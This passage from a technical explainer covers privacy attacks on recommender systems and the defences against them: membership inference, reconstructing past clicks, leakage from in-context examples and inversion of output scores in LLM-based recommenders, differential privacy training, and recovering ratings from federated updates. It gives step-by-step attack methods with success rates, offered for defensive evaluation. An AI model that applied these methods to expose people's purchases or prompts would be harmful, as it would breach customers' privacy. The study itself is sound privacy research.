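3. Factorize a separate table of ratings to obtain a vector for every item.
4. For each user, average the vectors of the past items, average the vectors of the recommended items, and subtract the second average from the first.
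5. Train a classifier to distinguish members from non-members by this difference.
6. Compute the difference for the target, using the real recommender's list, and apply the classifier.

The attack needs item embeddings, but the attacker estimates them in step 3 and never sees the company's.

In the five-product example from the first section, suppose a customer has bought running shoes, whose vector is (0.1, 0.9, 0.1). A recommender trained on this purchase might suggest energy gels, (0.2, 0.8, 0.3). Subtracting the gels' vector from the shoes' vector gives (−0.1, 0.1, −0.2), which has length 0.24. A recommender without the customer's data might suggest nappies because they sell well. The difference is then (−0.7, 0.9, −0.4), with length 1.21.

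In 2021 tests on film and music data, an attacker who knew the recommender's algorithm and had similar data to train a substitute reached an AUC of 0.775 to 0.998. When the substitute used a different algorithm, the AUC ranged from 0.494, no better than guessing, to 0.976. The attacker usually saw 100 recommendations per person. In one test on MovieLens-1M, cutting this to 20 lowered the AUC from 0.998 to 0.764.

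As a defence, Zhang and colleagues proposed *popularity randomization*, in which the recommender gives each non-member a random tenth of a larger pool of popular items. This lowered the attack's AUC from 0.987 to 0.576 for one recommender on Amazon music data, but the AUC was still 0.812 for the simplest recommender on the same data.

This defence leaves the members' recommendations unchanged. It works because every non-member in the original test had received the same list, which the classifier could learn to recognize. The survey *Membership Inference Attacks on Recommender Systems* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a later attack that uses that list directly and needs no substitute recommender. The attacker opens an empty account to see the popular items, then checks whether the target's recommendations are closer to those items or to the target's own history.

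### Non-members who are already customers

Chi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference Recommendation based Membership Inference Attack against Hybrid-based Recommender Systems*, object that these tests treated only brand-new users as non-members. An existing customer can also be a non-member, for example after opting out of data collection. Many services also personalize recommendations for new users. A *hybrid recommender* does this using details such as age, gender and occupation, combined with past purchases when available.

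Their attack on hybrid recommenders requests two lists for the target. The recommender computes one from the person's history and details, and the other, called the reference, from the details alone. The attacker again estimates item vectors by factorizing a table of ratings collected elsewhere, then computes

$$\rho = \frac{\|v_t - v_h\|}{\|v_t - v_r\|}$$

where $v_h$ is the average vector of the person's past items, $v_t$ that of the normal recommendations and $v_r$ that of the reference list. If $\rho$ is below 1, the normal recommendations are closer to the person's history than to the reference, and the attack classifies the person as a member.

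Suppose the recommender normally shows energy gels to the customer with the running shoes, but shows the paperback to someone of the same age and gender with no history. The distance from the gels to the shoes is 0.24 and to the paperback 0.85, so $\rho$ is 0.29 and the customer counts as a member.

Chi and colleagues tested two hybrid recommenders, DropoutNet and Heater, on film ratings. The last two columns show the share of members that each attack found when it wrongly flagged 1 percent of non-members:

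| Recommender | Data | Correct decisions, new attack | Members found, new attack | Members found, Zhang and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DropoutNet | MovieLens-1M | 93% | 99.8% | 25% |
| DropoutNet | MovieLens-100K | 91% | 69% | 21% |
| Heater | MovieLens-1M | 84% | 98% | 25% |
| Heater | MovieLens-100K | 75% | 56% | 3% |

At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the older attack found up to 25 percent of members, while random guessing would find 1 percent. The attack had therefore picked up some information about membership, although only 49 to 55 percent of its decisions were correct, which Chi and colleagues describe as almost equal to random guessing. It probably used a poor threshold. A company that looked only at the share of correct decisions would have missed this leak.

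The new attack could make mistakes when a recommender uses a customer's history to make suggestions but never trains on it. The suggestions may then resemble a non-member's history too, which would push $\rho$ below 1.

Chi and colleagues also added noise to users' histories, which they describe as user-level differential privacy. For DropoutNet on MovieLens-100K, 78 percent of the attack's decisions were still correct at $\varepsilon = 0.5$. With equal numbers of members and non-members and a very small $\delta$, user-level differential privacy at that $\varepsilon$ would limit any attack to about 62 percent, so the noise probably did not provide the stated protection.

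### Testing for a single purchase

An attacker who learns that a large shop trained its recommender on a person's data may find out only that the person shops there. A single purchase, especially a rare one, can reveal much more. The survey by He and colleagues gives the example of a health recommender, where a treatment for HIV is more sensitive than one for flu.

The survey describes MINER, a 2024 attack that tests whether a recommender trained on a particular purchase. For the product in question, $i$, and each recommended product $i'$, it computes

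$$\frac{d(e_i, e_{i'})}{\log_2(r_{i'} + 1)}$$

where $d$ is the distance between the two item vectors and $r_{i'}$ is the recommended product's place in the list. A product in first place counts three times as much as one in seventh. The classifier that receives these numbers has two branches. One learns from purchases as they occur, most of which are of popular products, and the other from a rebalanced sample in which rare products have more weight.

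MINER needs item vectors that incorporate a knowledge graph, a database of facts that link products to each other, and an outsider would have to estimate these vectors. The attack was accurate for both popular and rare products, but He et al. report that it performs poorly when only a few false alarms are allowed. This is a serious weakness for rare purchases, where false alarms can easily outnumber real cases, as they can with rare traits.

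RecLiRA, another attack in the survey, does better at low false-alarm rates and works with many kinds of recommender. The attacker trains some substitute recommenders on data that includes the purchase and others on data that doesn't, then compares the target's confidence score with scores from both groups. The attacker transforms each score $q$ to $\log(q/(1-q))$, which makes the scores easier to model with bell curves.

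Suppose the transformed scores average 2.5 with the purchase and 0.5 without it, each with a standard deviation of 1. If the target's confidence is 0.9, its transformed score is 2.2, which is about four times as likely with the purchase as without it. RecLiRA needs the target's confidence scores but not embeddings. Outsiders rarely see those scores, so the method is more useful to a company checking its own recommender.

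Even a successful attack may not be detecting whose data was used in training. Two people with similar tastes can get similar recommendations even if the recommender was trained on only one of them, and bestsellers appear in almost everyone's list. He et al. therefore want tests to account for how similar members (people in the training data) and non-members are. They also point out that attackers rarely have data like the company's, that the item vectors attackers estimate may differ from the real ones, and that a list of ten or fewer recommendations often contains too little information.

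A purchase can also be real without being in the training data. If a shop leaves a purchase out of that data, the correct answer in a membership test is "non-member", even though the customer bought the product.

### Past clicks from the items on the screen

An attacker who sees what a service shows someone can also try to guess what that person clicked on earlier. *On the User Behavior Leakage from Recommender System Exposure* (Xin, Yang and colleagues, 2022) points out that companies protect click histories more carefully than records of what they displayed, and that departments may share the display records.

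The attack takes ten displayed items and tries to infer the five items that the user clicked just before. It looks up a vector for each displayed item and combines the ten vectors, in the simplest version by averaging them. A second network then predicts the clicks, either all at once or one at a time, starting with the latest. The attack learns the item vectors during its own training, so it doesn't need the company's, but it does need displayed items together with click histories from many other users. The researchers trained the attack on data from 80 percent of users and tested it on others.

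They used data from Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, and MIND, a collection of records from a news site. The results depend on how many guesses the attack may make:

| Data | Clicks found with 25 guesses | Clicks found with 50 guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Zhihu | 15% | 24% |
| MIND | 59% | 88% |

Xin and colleagues call the second column "Recall@10" because the attack gets ten guesses for each of the five clicks. On the news site, it found 4.4 of the five clicks on average, with at least 45 of its 50 guesses wrong. On Zhihu, it found only 1.2. Random guessing would have found almost none, but the researchers don't compare the attack with guessing the most popular articles, which could work quite well for news because many people read the same stories on the same day.

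Simply averaging the displayed items gave the best results in the second column for both datasets, so the attack doesn't require a sophisticated way to combine them. The attack also worked better with ten displayed items than with a longer list.

### Mixing in random items

Xin and colleagues tried to hide past clicks by replacing some of the displayed items. On Zhihu, replacing a random fifth with items from the whole catalogue reduced the leak by about 40 percent and kept about 80 percent of the recommendation accuracy.

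Replacing the items most similar to the user's history protected the user better than replacing the least similar ones, but it made the recommendations less accurate. The company can use its own item embeddings to choose which items to replace. Replacements from the whole catalogue hid the clicks better than popular items did, although some popular replacements reduced accuracy less.

The protection is probably weaker than these results suggest, because the researchers tested it against an attack trained only on unaltered lists. An attacker who knew about the defence could train on altered lists and learn to ignore items that don't fit with the rest. If the random items change each time the page loads, the attacker could also filter them out, as with repeated noisy releases of a purchase history. A company should therefore retrain the attack on altered lists before it decides how many items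 to replace.

### Other customers' histories in a prompt

Some recommenders prompt a language model with instructions, the current user's history and a few examples. Each example can contain a real customer's history and the recommendations that customer received. In *Membership Inference Attacks on In-Context Examples in LLM-based Recommender Systems*, He, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether a user of such a service could find out if a particular person's data was in the examples.

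The attacker knows the person's history and past recommendations, and sees only the items that the service recommends. The first attack, ItemMem, doesn't use embeddings. It sends an ordinary request with the person's history and counts how many of the earlier recommendations reappear. Many repeats suggest that the person's data is among the examples in the model's prompt, because language models tend to repeat recommendations from those examples. In a test with ten films per list, the best threshold was about six to ten repeated films.

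In the second attack, RecInertia, the attacker replaces one or more items in the person's history with very different ones. The model tends to stick to its earlier recommendations if the person is in the examples, and otherwise adapts to the altered history. The attacker joins the titles in each list of recommendations, before and after the change, turns each list into a vector with a general-purpose text encoder, and computes the cosine similarity between the two. The best similarity threshold for inferring that the person is in the examples was between 0.6 and 0.85. The attacker chooses the encoder, so the embeddings don't come from the shop or its language model.

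He et al. tested six freely available models on film, book and beauty product data. Both attacks worked when there were no defences, but an attack based on the similarity between a person's history and recommendations failed. Asking the model directly whether it had seen a user with a certain history also worked well, though the shop could prevent this by telling the model not to answer such questions.

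That instruction didn't reliably stop ItemMem or RecInertia, because their requests look like normal ones. Adding a second model to reject recommendations too similar to the prompt's examples helped in some cases, especially with beauty products. RecInertia became weaker when the attacker changed more items, and often when the prompt contained more examples.

The models had probably not learned the answers before the test. When given all but one of a user's films, the three models with reported figures named the missing film at most 0.22 percent of the time. However, each setting had only 100 members and 100 non-members, so a false-alarm rate of 1 percent meant wrongly identifying one non-member as a member. The tests also used at most ten examples per prompt. A shop could avoid this leak by writing examples about invented customers, as long as it didn't copy them from real histories.

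A company can instead fine-tune a language model on customers' histories. *Membership Inference Attack against Large Language Model-based Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes a way to infer whether a person's history was in the training data. The attacker trains a reference model to imitate the target, using different procedures for known members and non-members. A classifier then predicts membership from signals such as confidence, prediction error and a model's internal vectors. Those vectors presumably come from the reference model, because the attacker doesn't know the target's architecture. The test assumes that the attacker already has 5 percent of the members' data. If a company trained on a million customers, the attacker would need the records of about 50,000 of them, which few outsiders could obtain.

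### Recovering the prompt from output scores

*Privacy Risks of LLM-Empowered Recommender Systems* describes an attacker who tries to reconstruct the whole prompt, including the current user's history, age and gender. The attacker needs the language model's scores for each possible next word, not just the displayed recommendations. In the paper's scenario, the attacker intercepts these scores when the model sends them to another part of the recommender.

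The researchers used public ratings to build 1.5 million artificial prompts for films and another 1.5 million for books. They sent such prompts to the target recommender, recorded its scores and trained an inversion model to reconstruct the prompts from the scores. For each intercepted set of scores, the model generates several possible prompts. The attacker sends these to the recommender and keeps the one whose scores are closest to the intercepted ones. The attacker doesn't need the shop's item table because the inversion model computes the embeddings it uses from the scores.

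They tested two recommenders. TallRec represents items only by their titles, while CoLLM also uses embeddings learned from user behaviour:

| Recommender | Data | Item titles recovered | Age and gender both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| TallRec | Films | 65% | 87% |
| TallRec | Books | 35% | 83% |
| CoLLM | Films | 51% | 50% |
| CoLLM | Books | 26% | 28% |

The inversion model needed training on the right kind of prompt. A model trained on general instructions recovered almost no titles and no complete pairs of age and gender. The attack also worked better on titles the model had seen in training. The training prompts included 96 percent of the film titles in the test but only 83 percent of the book titles. The attack almost never recovered book titles longer than 20 tokens.

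Longer histories were harder to reconstruct, and the attack's scores fell by about 20 to 24 percent as the number of titles in a prompt grew from three to eleven. Making the recommender worse gave little protection. Damaging TallRec's training data lowered the model's AUC for predicting what users liked from 0.66 to 0.59, but the attack still recovered 63 percent of film titles.

A company can block the attack by keeping the scores on the server that runs the language model and sending only the final recommendations. If another system needs the scores, the company should encrypt the connection and protect stored scores as carefully as the prompts.

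## Training item embeddings with differential privacy

Membership attacks work because a person's data changes what a recommender learns. A company can limit that change in advance by training its item embeddings with differential privacy. The details depend on the recommender, but the company always has to:

1. Decide whether to protect a single rating or everything that one user contributed.
2. Limit the influence of each rating or user by clipping large contributions, which means scaling them down to a fixed maximum size. To protect whole users, it may also drop some of their ratings or give each one less weight.
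3. Add enough random noise to hide that influence.
4. Add up the privacy spent over the whole of training.

### Protecting a rating or a user

Protecting all of a user's purchases takes much more noise than protecting one. *Learning discrete distributions* (Liu, Suresh et al., 2021) studies this in a simple setting, like a shop estimating each product's share of sales. Switching one purchase to another product changes two counts by 1 each, a total change of 2. Switching all $m$ of a user's purchases can change the counts by a total of up to $2m$. With 100 purchases per user, the standard method therefore needs 100 times as much noise.

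The counts are also 100 times larger, so the noise distorts the estimated shares as much as if each user had made one purchase, and more purchases per user don't reduce the distortion. A better method by Liu and colleagues reduces the number of extra users that privacy requires by a factor of up to about $\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the number of purchases per user, or ten for 100 purchases. It assumes that everyone's purchases follow the same distribution, which isn't true of real shoppers.

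### The noisy gradient step

Neural recommenders usually learn by gradient descent. The private version, DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent), clips each example's gradient and adds noise to the sum. Ghazi, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Sparsity-Preserving Differentially Private Training of Large Embedding Models*, write the step for a batch of $B$ examples as

$$\tilde{g} = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B} \frac{g_i}{\max(1, \|g_i\|/C)} + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, \tilde{g}$$

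Here $g_i$ is the gradient of example $i$, $C$ is the maximum length, $\theta$ are the model's parameters, and $\eta$ is the step size. Each coordinate of the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma C$.

With $C = 1$ and $\sigma = 1$, clipping shrinks the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, to (0.6, 0.8). It leaves the gradient (0.3, 0.4) unchanged because its length is only 0.5. The two then sum to (0.9, 1.2), and the noise, about 1 in each position, is about as large as the sum. With 2,048 examples, the sum's length could reach 2,048 while the noise stayed the same, which is why private training works best with large batches and patterns that many people share.

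A program called a privacy accountant computes the total epsilon. It takes into account that each step uses a random sample, so any one example is absent from most steps. Ghazi and colleagues point out that this calculation assumes each example enters a batch independently, but the common practice, which they also follow, is to shuffle the data and cut them into batches of equal size. The stated epsilon therefore doesn't strictly apply to the resulting model.

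In this form DP-SGD protects one example, such as one rating or one view of an advert. To protect a user, the company has to clip the combined gradient of all that user's examples.

### Noise in large embedding tables

Yahoo's prod2vec table has 2.1 million rows of 300 numbers, or 630 million numbers. If each example involves one product, a batch of 2,048 examples produces gradients for at most 2,048 rows, about 0.1 percent of the table. Ordinary training saves time by updating only those rows, and much of the hardware and software for large recommenders relies on this. But DP-SGD has to add noise to every row in every step, so it can't skip the rest of the table.

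Adding noise only to the embedding rows of products in the batch would reveal which products those were. Suppose only one customer ever bought a certain medical device. If the device's row changes, that customer's purchase was in the batch, however much noise the new row contains.

*Privacy-Utility-Bias Trade-offs for Privacy-Preserving Recommender Systems* (Parsarad and Wagner, 2025) describes a method called EANA that adds noise only where the gradient isn't zero. EANA's privacy guarantee holds only if the attacker sees nothing but the final model. A shop that keeps training the model and sends its partners a new embedding table every week would not meet that condition.

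Ghazi and colleagues propose two methods that choose the rows privately. DP-FEST selects the most frequent items before training and adds noise only to their rows. It doesn't train the rows of the other items. If the company can tell from public data which items are frequent, the selection uses none of its epsilon. Otherwise, the company has to select the items privately, which uses part of its epsilon.

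DP-AdaFEST makes a new choice for each batch:

1. Count how many examples use each row, after limiting the influence of each example on the counts.
2. Add noise to every count, including the zeros.
3. Keep the rows whose noisy count reaches a threshold.
4. Apply the noisy gradient step to those rows and leave the others unchanged.

The counts use up some privacy too. If they have noise level $\sigma_1$ and the gradients have $\sigma_2$, the two together cost as much as a single noise level $\sigma$ with

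$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2} = \frac{1}{\sigma_1^2} + \frac{1}{\sigma_2^2}$$

The counts can tolerate a lot of noise. Ghazi and colleagues got the best accuracy when the noise on the counts, $\sigma_1$, was five or ten times the noise on the gradients, $\sigma_2$. At a ratio of five, the gradients need only 2 percent more noise than they would without the selection.

They tested both methods by predicting clicks on adverts, using about 45 million records from the advertising company Criteo. DP-AdaFEST made the gradient more than 500,000 times smaller than in DP-SGD, while the AUC fell by less than 0.005. Selecting frequent items first and then applying DP-AdaFEST made it over a million times smaller. In another test, the model kept learning as new data arrived. DP-FEST did much worse when it chose items using only the first day's data than when it kept updating its selection, and DP-AdaFEST did better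 than either version.

A smaller gradient saves computation but does not lower epsilon. The guarantee in these tests covers only one advert shown to one person, not everything that person saw. Saving computation this way also makes the embeddings of rare items worse, because an item that few examples in a batch use will seldom reach the threshold, so the model learns very little about it. The overall AUC may not show this loss, since most examples involve frequent items.

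### Private alternating least squares

Chien, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Private Alternating Least Squares*, protect whole users without computing gradients. They start from the matrix factorization procedure that solves in turn for the user vectors and the item vectors. An item's vector depends on its raters only through two sums, so they add noise to both:

$$v_j = \Big(\lambda I + \sum_{i} u_i u_i^{\top} + G_j\Big)^{-1} \Big(\sum_{i} M_{ij}\, u_i + g_j\Big)$$

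The sums run over the users who rated item $j$, with at most $k$ ratings kept per user. The method clips each rating to a maximum $\Gamma_M$ and each user vector to a maximum length $\Gamma_u$. The noise $G_j$ in the matrix has standard deviation $\sigma\,\Gamma_u^2$, and the noise $g_j$ in the vector has standard deviation $\sigma\,\Gamma_u \Gamma_M$. The noise can give the matrix negative eigenvalues, which make the solution unstable, so the method sets them to zero. Chien and colleagues found that accuracy was very poor without this correction.

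The method computes each user's vector from their exact ratings, without adding noise. It satisfies *joint differential privacy*, which limits what everyone else's results can reveal about a user but not what the user's own results reveal. Some such exception is unavoidable, because recommendations that hardly depended on the user's ratings would not be personal. The platform still needs the ratings and user vectors to compute the sums, so users have to trust it.

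For $T$ rounds of training, the required noise level is

$$\sigma = \frac{\sqrt{2kT\left(\varepsilon + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)}}{\varepsilon}$$

If the company keeps 50 ratings per user and trains for five rounds with $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, $\sigma$ is about 79. In units of $\Gamma_u^2$, each user adds at most 1 to any entry of the matrix. The 20 raters of an obscure film therefore add at most 20, far less than the noise, while the 20,000 raters of a blockbuster can add up to 20,000. With $\varepsilon = 10$, $\sigma$ falls to about 10.

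The privacy spent follows from

$$\rho^2 = \frac{kT}{2\sigma^2}, \qquad \varepsilon = \rho^2 + 2\rho\sqrt{\ln\tfrac{1}{\delta}}$$

When a company retrains on the same users, the values of $\rho^2$ add up. A table with $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$ has $\rho^2$ of about 0.021. If the company publishes a new table every week for a year, the total is about 1.08, which corresponds to an epsilon of about 8. This is much lower than the 52 it would get by adding the epsilons, but it is still a weak guarantee.

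Alternating least squares needs few rounds, which keeps $T$ small. On the 400 most popular films in MovieLens-10M, Chien and colleagues' method had prediction errors 7 to 11.6 percent smaller than the best earlier private method. It also matched that method's accuracy with only 23 percent of the users. On MovieLens-20M, it found about as many of the films that users went on to rate as earlier studies reported for matrix factorization without privacy.

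### The cost to rare items

Results were worse on the full MovieLens-10M catalogue, where the most popular fifth of the films received more than 85 percent of the ratings. The method can't add less noise to rare films without exposing the few people who rated them. The noisy vectors of rare films also degrade the user vectors computed from them, which in turn degrade the vectors of other films.

Chien and colleagues therefore train only on films that are popular enough, which they choose using noisy counts. For any other film, the system predicts the user's average rating, so it can't rank the rare films against each other for that user.

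When a user has rated more than $k$ of the remaining films, the method keeps the ratings of the $k$ least popular. At $\varepsilon = 10$, this lowered the typical prediction error from 0.870 to 0.854 stars, compared with 0.785 for ordinary training. About two fifths of the remaining gap comes from discarding ratings rather than from noise, since ordinary training on only 50 ratings per user had an error of 0.812.

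Krichene, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Task Differential Privacy Under Distribution Skew*, give ratings different weights instead. As Curmei and colleagues state the rule, the weights $W_{ij}$ of user $i$'s ratings must satisfy

$$\sum_{j} W_{ij}^2 \le \frac{\varepsilon^2}{4T\left(\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + \varepsilon\right)}$$

If each user's ratings are weighted equally, a rating by a user with 400 ratings counts half as much as one by a user with 100. Krichene and colleagues shift the weight towards rare items, which need it more. This significantly improved recommendations on data with many rare items and set records on two standard benchmarks.

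### Public item features

Public information about items can partly make up for the noise. Curmei and colleagues extended private alternating least squares in 2023 by treating each feature of a film, such as its director, as an extra user who has "rated" every film with that feature. These ratings contain no private data, so their sums need no noise:

$$v_j = \left(\hat{A}_j + \alpha A'_j\right)^{-1}\left(\hat{b}_j + \alpha b'_j\right)$$

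$\hat{A}_j$ and $\hat{b}_j$ are the noisy sums from real users, and $A'_j$ and $b'_j$ are the exact sums from the features. A larger $\alpha$ makes an item's vector depend more on the features. Changing $\alpha$ does not affect epsilon.

The experiments on MovieLens-10M used three kinds of public data: Wikidata metadata (genres, topics and cast lists), lists of similar films, and ratings by up to 70,152 other people. At best, the public data closed 60 percent of the accuracy gap between private and ordinary training. The public ratings helped most overall, but Wikidata helped most for the less popular three quarters of the films. Cast lists alone provided most of that benefit, probably because a well-known actor links an obscure film to popular ones.

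Data treated as public can still reveal private information. The lists of similar films came from a recommender trained on MovieLens-20M without differential privacy. Curmei and colleagues excluded overlapping users from the public ratings but don't mention doing so for the similarity lists. If the data behind those lists included some of the protected users, the privacy guarantee would not cover what the lists reveal about them. A shop could make the same mistake by using an old item table as its public data.

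### Which users lose most

Parsarad and Wagner trained four recommenders with DP-SGD on MovieLens-1M and Yelp reviews of Arizona businesses. NCF, which combines a neural network with matrix factorization, lost less than 10 percent of its ranking quality (NDCG) at an epsilon of about 1. It scored about 0.6 on MovieLens and above 0.4 on Yelp. SVD and BPR, two simpler recommenders based on matrix factorization, lost more. A variational autoencoder (VAE), which compresses each user's history with a neural network, was the most sensitive to noise.

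These averages hide large differences between users. Parsarad and Wagner call someone a niche user if fewer than half of the items in their history are among the most popular fifth. Niche users had the lowest scores with every recommender:

| Recommender | Users | Data | NDCG with DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCF | Varied tastes | Best result | about 0.7 |
| NCF | Niche | MovieLens-1M | about 0.4 |
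| NCF | Niche | Yelp | about 0.3 |
| VAE | Niche | Both | near 0 |

Raising epsilon soon stopped improving recommendations for niche users, so noise only partly explains their poor results. Even with weak privacy, NCF and SVD recommended them films more than 3.5 times as popular as the ones they had watched. NCF also drew its recommendations from a smaller part of the catalogue when trained with DP-SGD, so its good average score comes partly from recommending popular films.

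Among items, by contrast, popular ones accounted for almost all of the measured loss, because rankings of unpopular items were poor at every level of privacy and noise could not make them much worse. With strong privacy, the recommenders often showed more unpopular items than before, because the noise made it harder to tell them from popular ones. The recommendations were worse as a result, even though the change may look fairer to the sellers of unpopular items.

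The study's epsilon covers a single rating, so it isn't comparable with the user-level epsilon of Chien and colleagues. The average MovieLens user in the study had 138 ratings. At $\varepsilon = 1$ per rating, the epsilon for that user's whole history could be as high as 138, which is too high to guarantee useful privacy.

Müllner and Schedl (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Targeted Differential Privacy*, add less noise by applying differential privacy only to the most stereotypical data, which are the most likely to reveal gender or age. They also use meta-learning to make the recommender less sensitive to this noise. In their tests, targeting lowered the measured privacy risk compared with applying differential privacy uniformly or to all the data, and meta-learning improved accuracy. However, the data left without noise have no privacy guarantee, and an unstereotypical purchase, such as a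 rare medicine, can still be very sensitive.

### What epsilon allows a membership test to do

User-level differential privacy limits every membership test, including those that nobody has invented yet. Suppose a test catches a share $t$ of members and wrongly flags a share $f$ of non-members. The definition applies to the outputs that the test labels "member" and also to those it labels "non-member". If $\delta$ is negligible, this gives

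$$t \le e^{\varepsilon} f, \qquad 1 - f \le e^{\varepsilon}(1 - t)$$

and therefore

$$t \le \min\left(e^{\varepsilon} f,\ 1 - e^{-\varepsilon}(1-f)\right)$$

For a test that wrongly flags 1 percent of non-members, the limits are:

| Epsilon | Most members the test can catch |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4% |
| 3 | 20% |
| 4 | 55% |
| 5 | 99.3% |
| 8 | 99.97% |

At $\varepsilon = 1$, a test can do little better than flagging people at random, but at $\varepsilon = 8$ the guarantee rules out almost nothing. Against an unprotected DropoutNet on MovieLens-1M, the attack by Chi and colleagues identified 99.8 percent of members at this false-alarm rate.

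The limits hold even against an attacker who knows every other user's data and chooses the best possible test. Real attackers usually know much less, so a recommender trained with $\varepsilon = 8$ may resist them well. Parsarad and Wagner cite a 2024 evaluation by Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, in which DP-SGD protected data better than several newer defences even at high epsilon. But at such a high epsilon, the company is relying on the results of the attacks it has tried rather than on the mathematical guarantee.

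There is little evidence from attacks on recommenders that add noise during training. The closest is the test by Chi and colleagues, who added noise to users' histories instead. For DropoutNet on MovieLens-100K, their results compare with the limits as follows:

| Stated epsilon | Correct decisions by the attack | Limit under the stated guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 78% | 62% |
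| 1 | 80% | 73% |
| No noise | 91% | None |

If the privacy guarantee were valid, an attack tested on equal numbers of members and non-members could exceed these limits only by luck, provided $\delta$ is negligible. This attack exceeded them at epsilon values of both 0.5 and 1. Comparing an attack's success with the limit can reveal errors in the code or in the calculation of epsilon, but a result below the limit does not prove that the guarantee holds.

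### What private training leaves exposed

Training the item table with differential privacy does not protect a customer's vector, which is still computed from the customer's exact history. Publishing the table can make leaked vectors more dangerous, because an attacker needs the table to recover purchases from a summed embedding. A company that publishes its item table should therefore be especially careful not to share customer vectors without separate protection.

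A customer's own recommendation list can also reveal their purchases to an attacker who doesn't know their history, and no amount of noise in training would prevent that. If the attacker already knows the history and the recommender treats members and non-members alike, the list reveals no more about membership than the embedding table does.

Private training also preserves general patterns, because recommendations depend on them. If thousands of customers buy prenatal vitamins and nappies together, removing one customer hardly changes the two products' vectors. An advertiser can use those vectors to guess that a new customer is pregnant, even though her purchases were not in the training data.

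## Protecting item embeddings trained on users' devices

In the private training methods described so far, the company still collects everyone's ratings before adding noise. Federated training leaves the ratings on users' devices, but the updates the devices send can reveal those ratings. To prevent this, devices can add noise to their updates or use cryptography that reveals only the sum of many users' updates to the server. A similar leak can occur after training, when a server looks up the embeddings of a user's items.

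### How a federated recommender learns

The server keeps the item table, and each device keeps its owner's ratings and user vector. Training repeats these steps:

1. The device downloads the current item table.
2. It adjusts the user vector to fit its owner's ratings.
3. It computes how each item vector should change and sends these updates to the server.
4. The server adds up the updates from all devices and changes the item table.

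### Working out ratings from updates

Chai, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Secure Federated Matrix Factorization*, proved that the server can work out a user's ratings from these updates. Apart from a constant factor, a user with vector $u$ who gave item $j$ the rating $r_j$ sends the update

$$G_j = e_j\, u, \qquad e_j = r_j - u \cdot v_j$$

where $e_j$ is the prediction error. The update is zero for every item the user hasn't rated.

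Suppose $u$ = (0.6, 0.8) and the user has rated two films, with vectors (2.5, 2.5) and (1.75, 1.5). The model predicts ratings of 3.5 and 2.25, but the real ratings are 4 and 2. The errors are therefore 0.5 and −0.25, and the device sends (0.3, 0.4) and (−0.15, −0.2).

The server immediately learns which two films the user has rated, because all other rows are zero. Both updates also lie along the same line, so the user vector must point along (0.6, 0.8) or in the opposite direction. Only its length is missing. If the length is $s$, the errors are $0.5/s$ and $-0.25/s$, and the ratings are

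$$r_1 = 3.5s + \frac{0.5}{s}, \qquad r_2 = 2.25s - \frac{0.25}{s}$$

If users can give only whole stars from one to five, $s = 1$ is the only length that makes both ratings valid. The opposite direction would make the first rating negative, so the server has recovered both ratings from one round.

A second round of updates reveals the user vector's length even if ratings aren't whole numbers of stars. Between rounds, the device adds a small multiple of $\sum_j e_j v_j$ to its user vector. With a step size of 0.1, the first number of the new vector is 0.768 times the second if the old length was 1, but 0.755 times if it was 2. The next updates reveal this ratio. Chai and colleagues also use the ratings being the same in both rounds, and solve the resulting equation numerically.

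If the device solves for its vector exactly, as in alternating least squares, the vector satisfies $\lambda u = \sum_j e_j v_j$, and the server can find the vector's length from a single round. Many systems add a term $\lambda v_j$ to each update to keep the item vectors small. This term offers no protection because the server already knows the item vectors and the training rule, as *Practical and Secure Federated Recommendation with Personalized Mask* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes.

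The proof assumes that the device uses the same ratings in both rounds and takes one training step in each. Sampling ratings at random or taking several steps per round would complicate the algebra, but the non-zero rows would still show which items the device had used. *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis on Federated Recommender System against Attribute Inference Attacks* (2022) found that updates can also reveal traits such as gender.

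Participants in the training can be attackers too. Gao, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Privacy Threats Against Federated Matrix Factorization*, consider two companies that train on the same products and average their item tables. Either company can double the average and subtract its own table to get the other's. The change since the previous round then gives the other company's update, from which the attacker can infer users' ratings much as the server can, but not their names.

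### Separating purchases from random negatives

A shop that records purchases instead of ratings only has examples of what people buy. Its users' devices therefore also train on negatives, which are random products the user hasn't bought. Negatives have non-zero updates too, so the server can't identify a user's purchases just by checking which products have non-zero updates.

The survey by He and colleagues describes an interaction-level attack on federated recommenders, in which the operator of a curious server tries to separate the purchases from the negatives. Such an operator follows the protocol but tries to learn more from the data the server receives.

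This can work because purchases and negatives produce updates in opposite directions. Suppose the model is trained to predict 1 for a purchase and 0 for a negative. If it predicts 0.7 for a purchase, the error is 0.3, and multiplying the error by the user vector (0.6, 0.8) gives the update (0.18, 0.24). If it predicts 0.2 for a negative, the error is −0.2 and the update is (−0.12, −0.16). Early in training, when all predictions are close to 0, purchases also produce much larger updates. The pattern is less exact in neural recommenders, but a server could train a classifier to recognize it.

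### Why the FedCRF test found little leakage

*FedCRF* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports much less leakage from a federated system in which each participant is a shop rather than one person. Each shop computes item vectors from titles, descriptions and brands, using an encoder that it also trains on its customers' purchases, and uploads only these vectors.

In the test, the attacker intercepts the vectors and tries to find out who bought a given product. The attacker looks up the most similar products and guesses that the same people bought them. Across six sets of results, each with three settings, the attack's F1 score was between 0.009 and 0.054.

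These scores are low partly because few customers buy any one product. The average kitchen product had 14 buyers among 18,028 customers, so guessing 14 customers at random would score about 0.0008, compared with up to 0.013 for the attack. However, the attacker also needs to know who bought the similar products, and an attacker who knows that could probably find similar products from public descriptions, without the uploaded vectors.

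This attack is much weaker than the algebraic one. It relies on similar products having the same buyers, while the algebraic attack uses exact updates to solve for one person's ratings. Low scores in the FedCRF test are therefore no evidence that individual devices can safely send unprotected updates.

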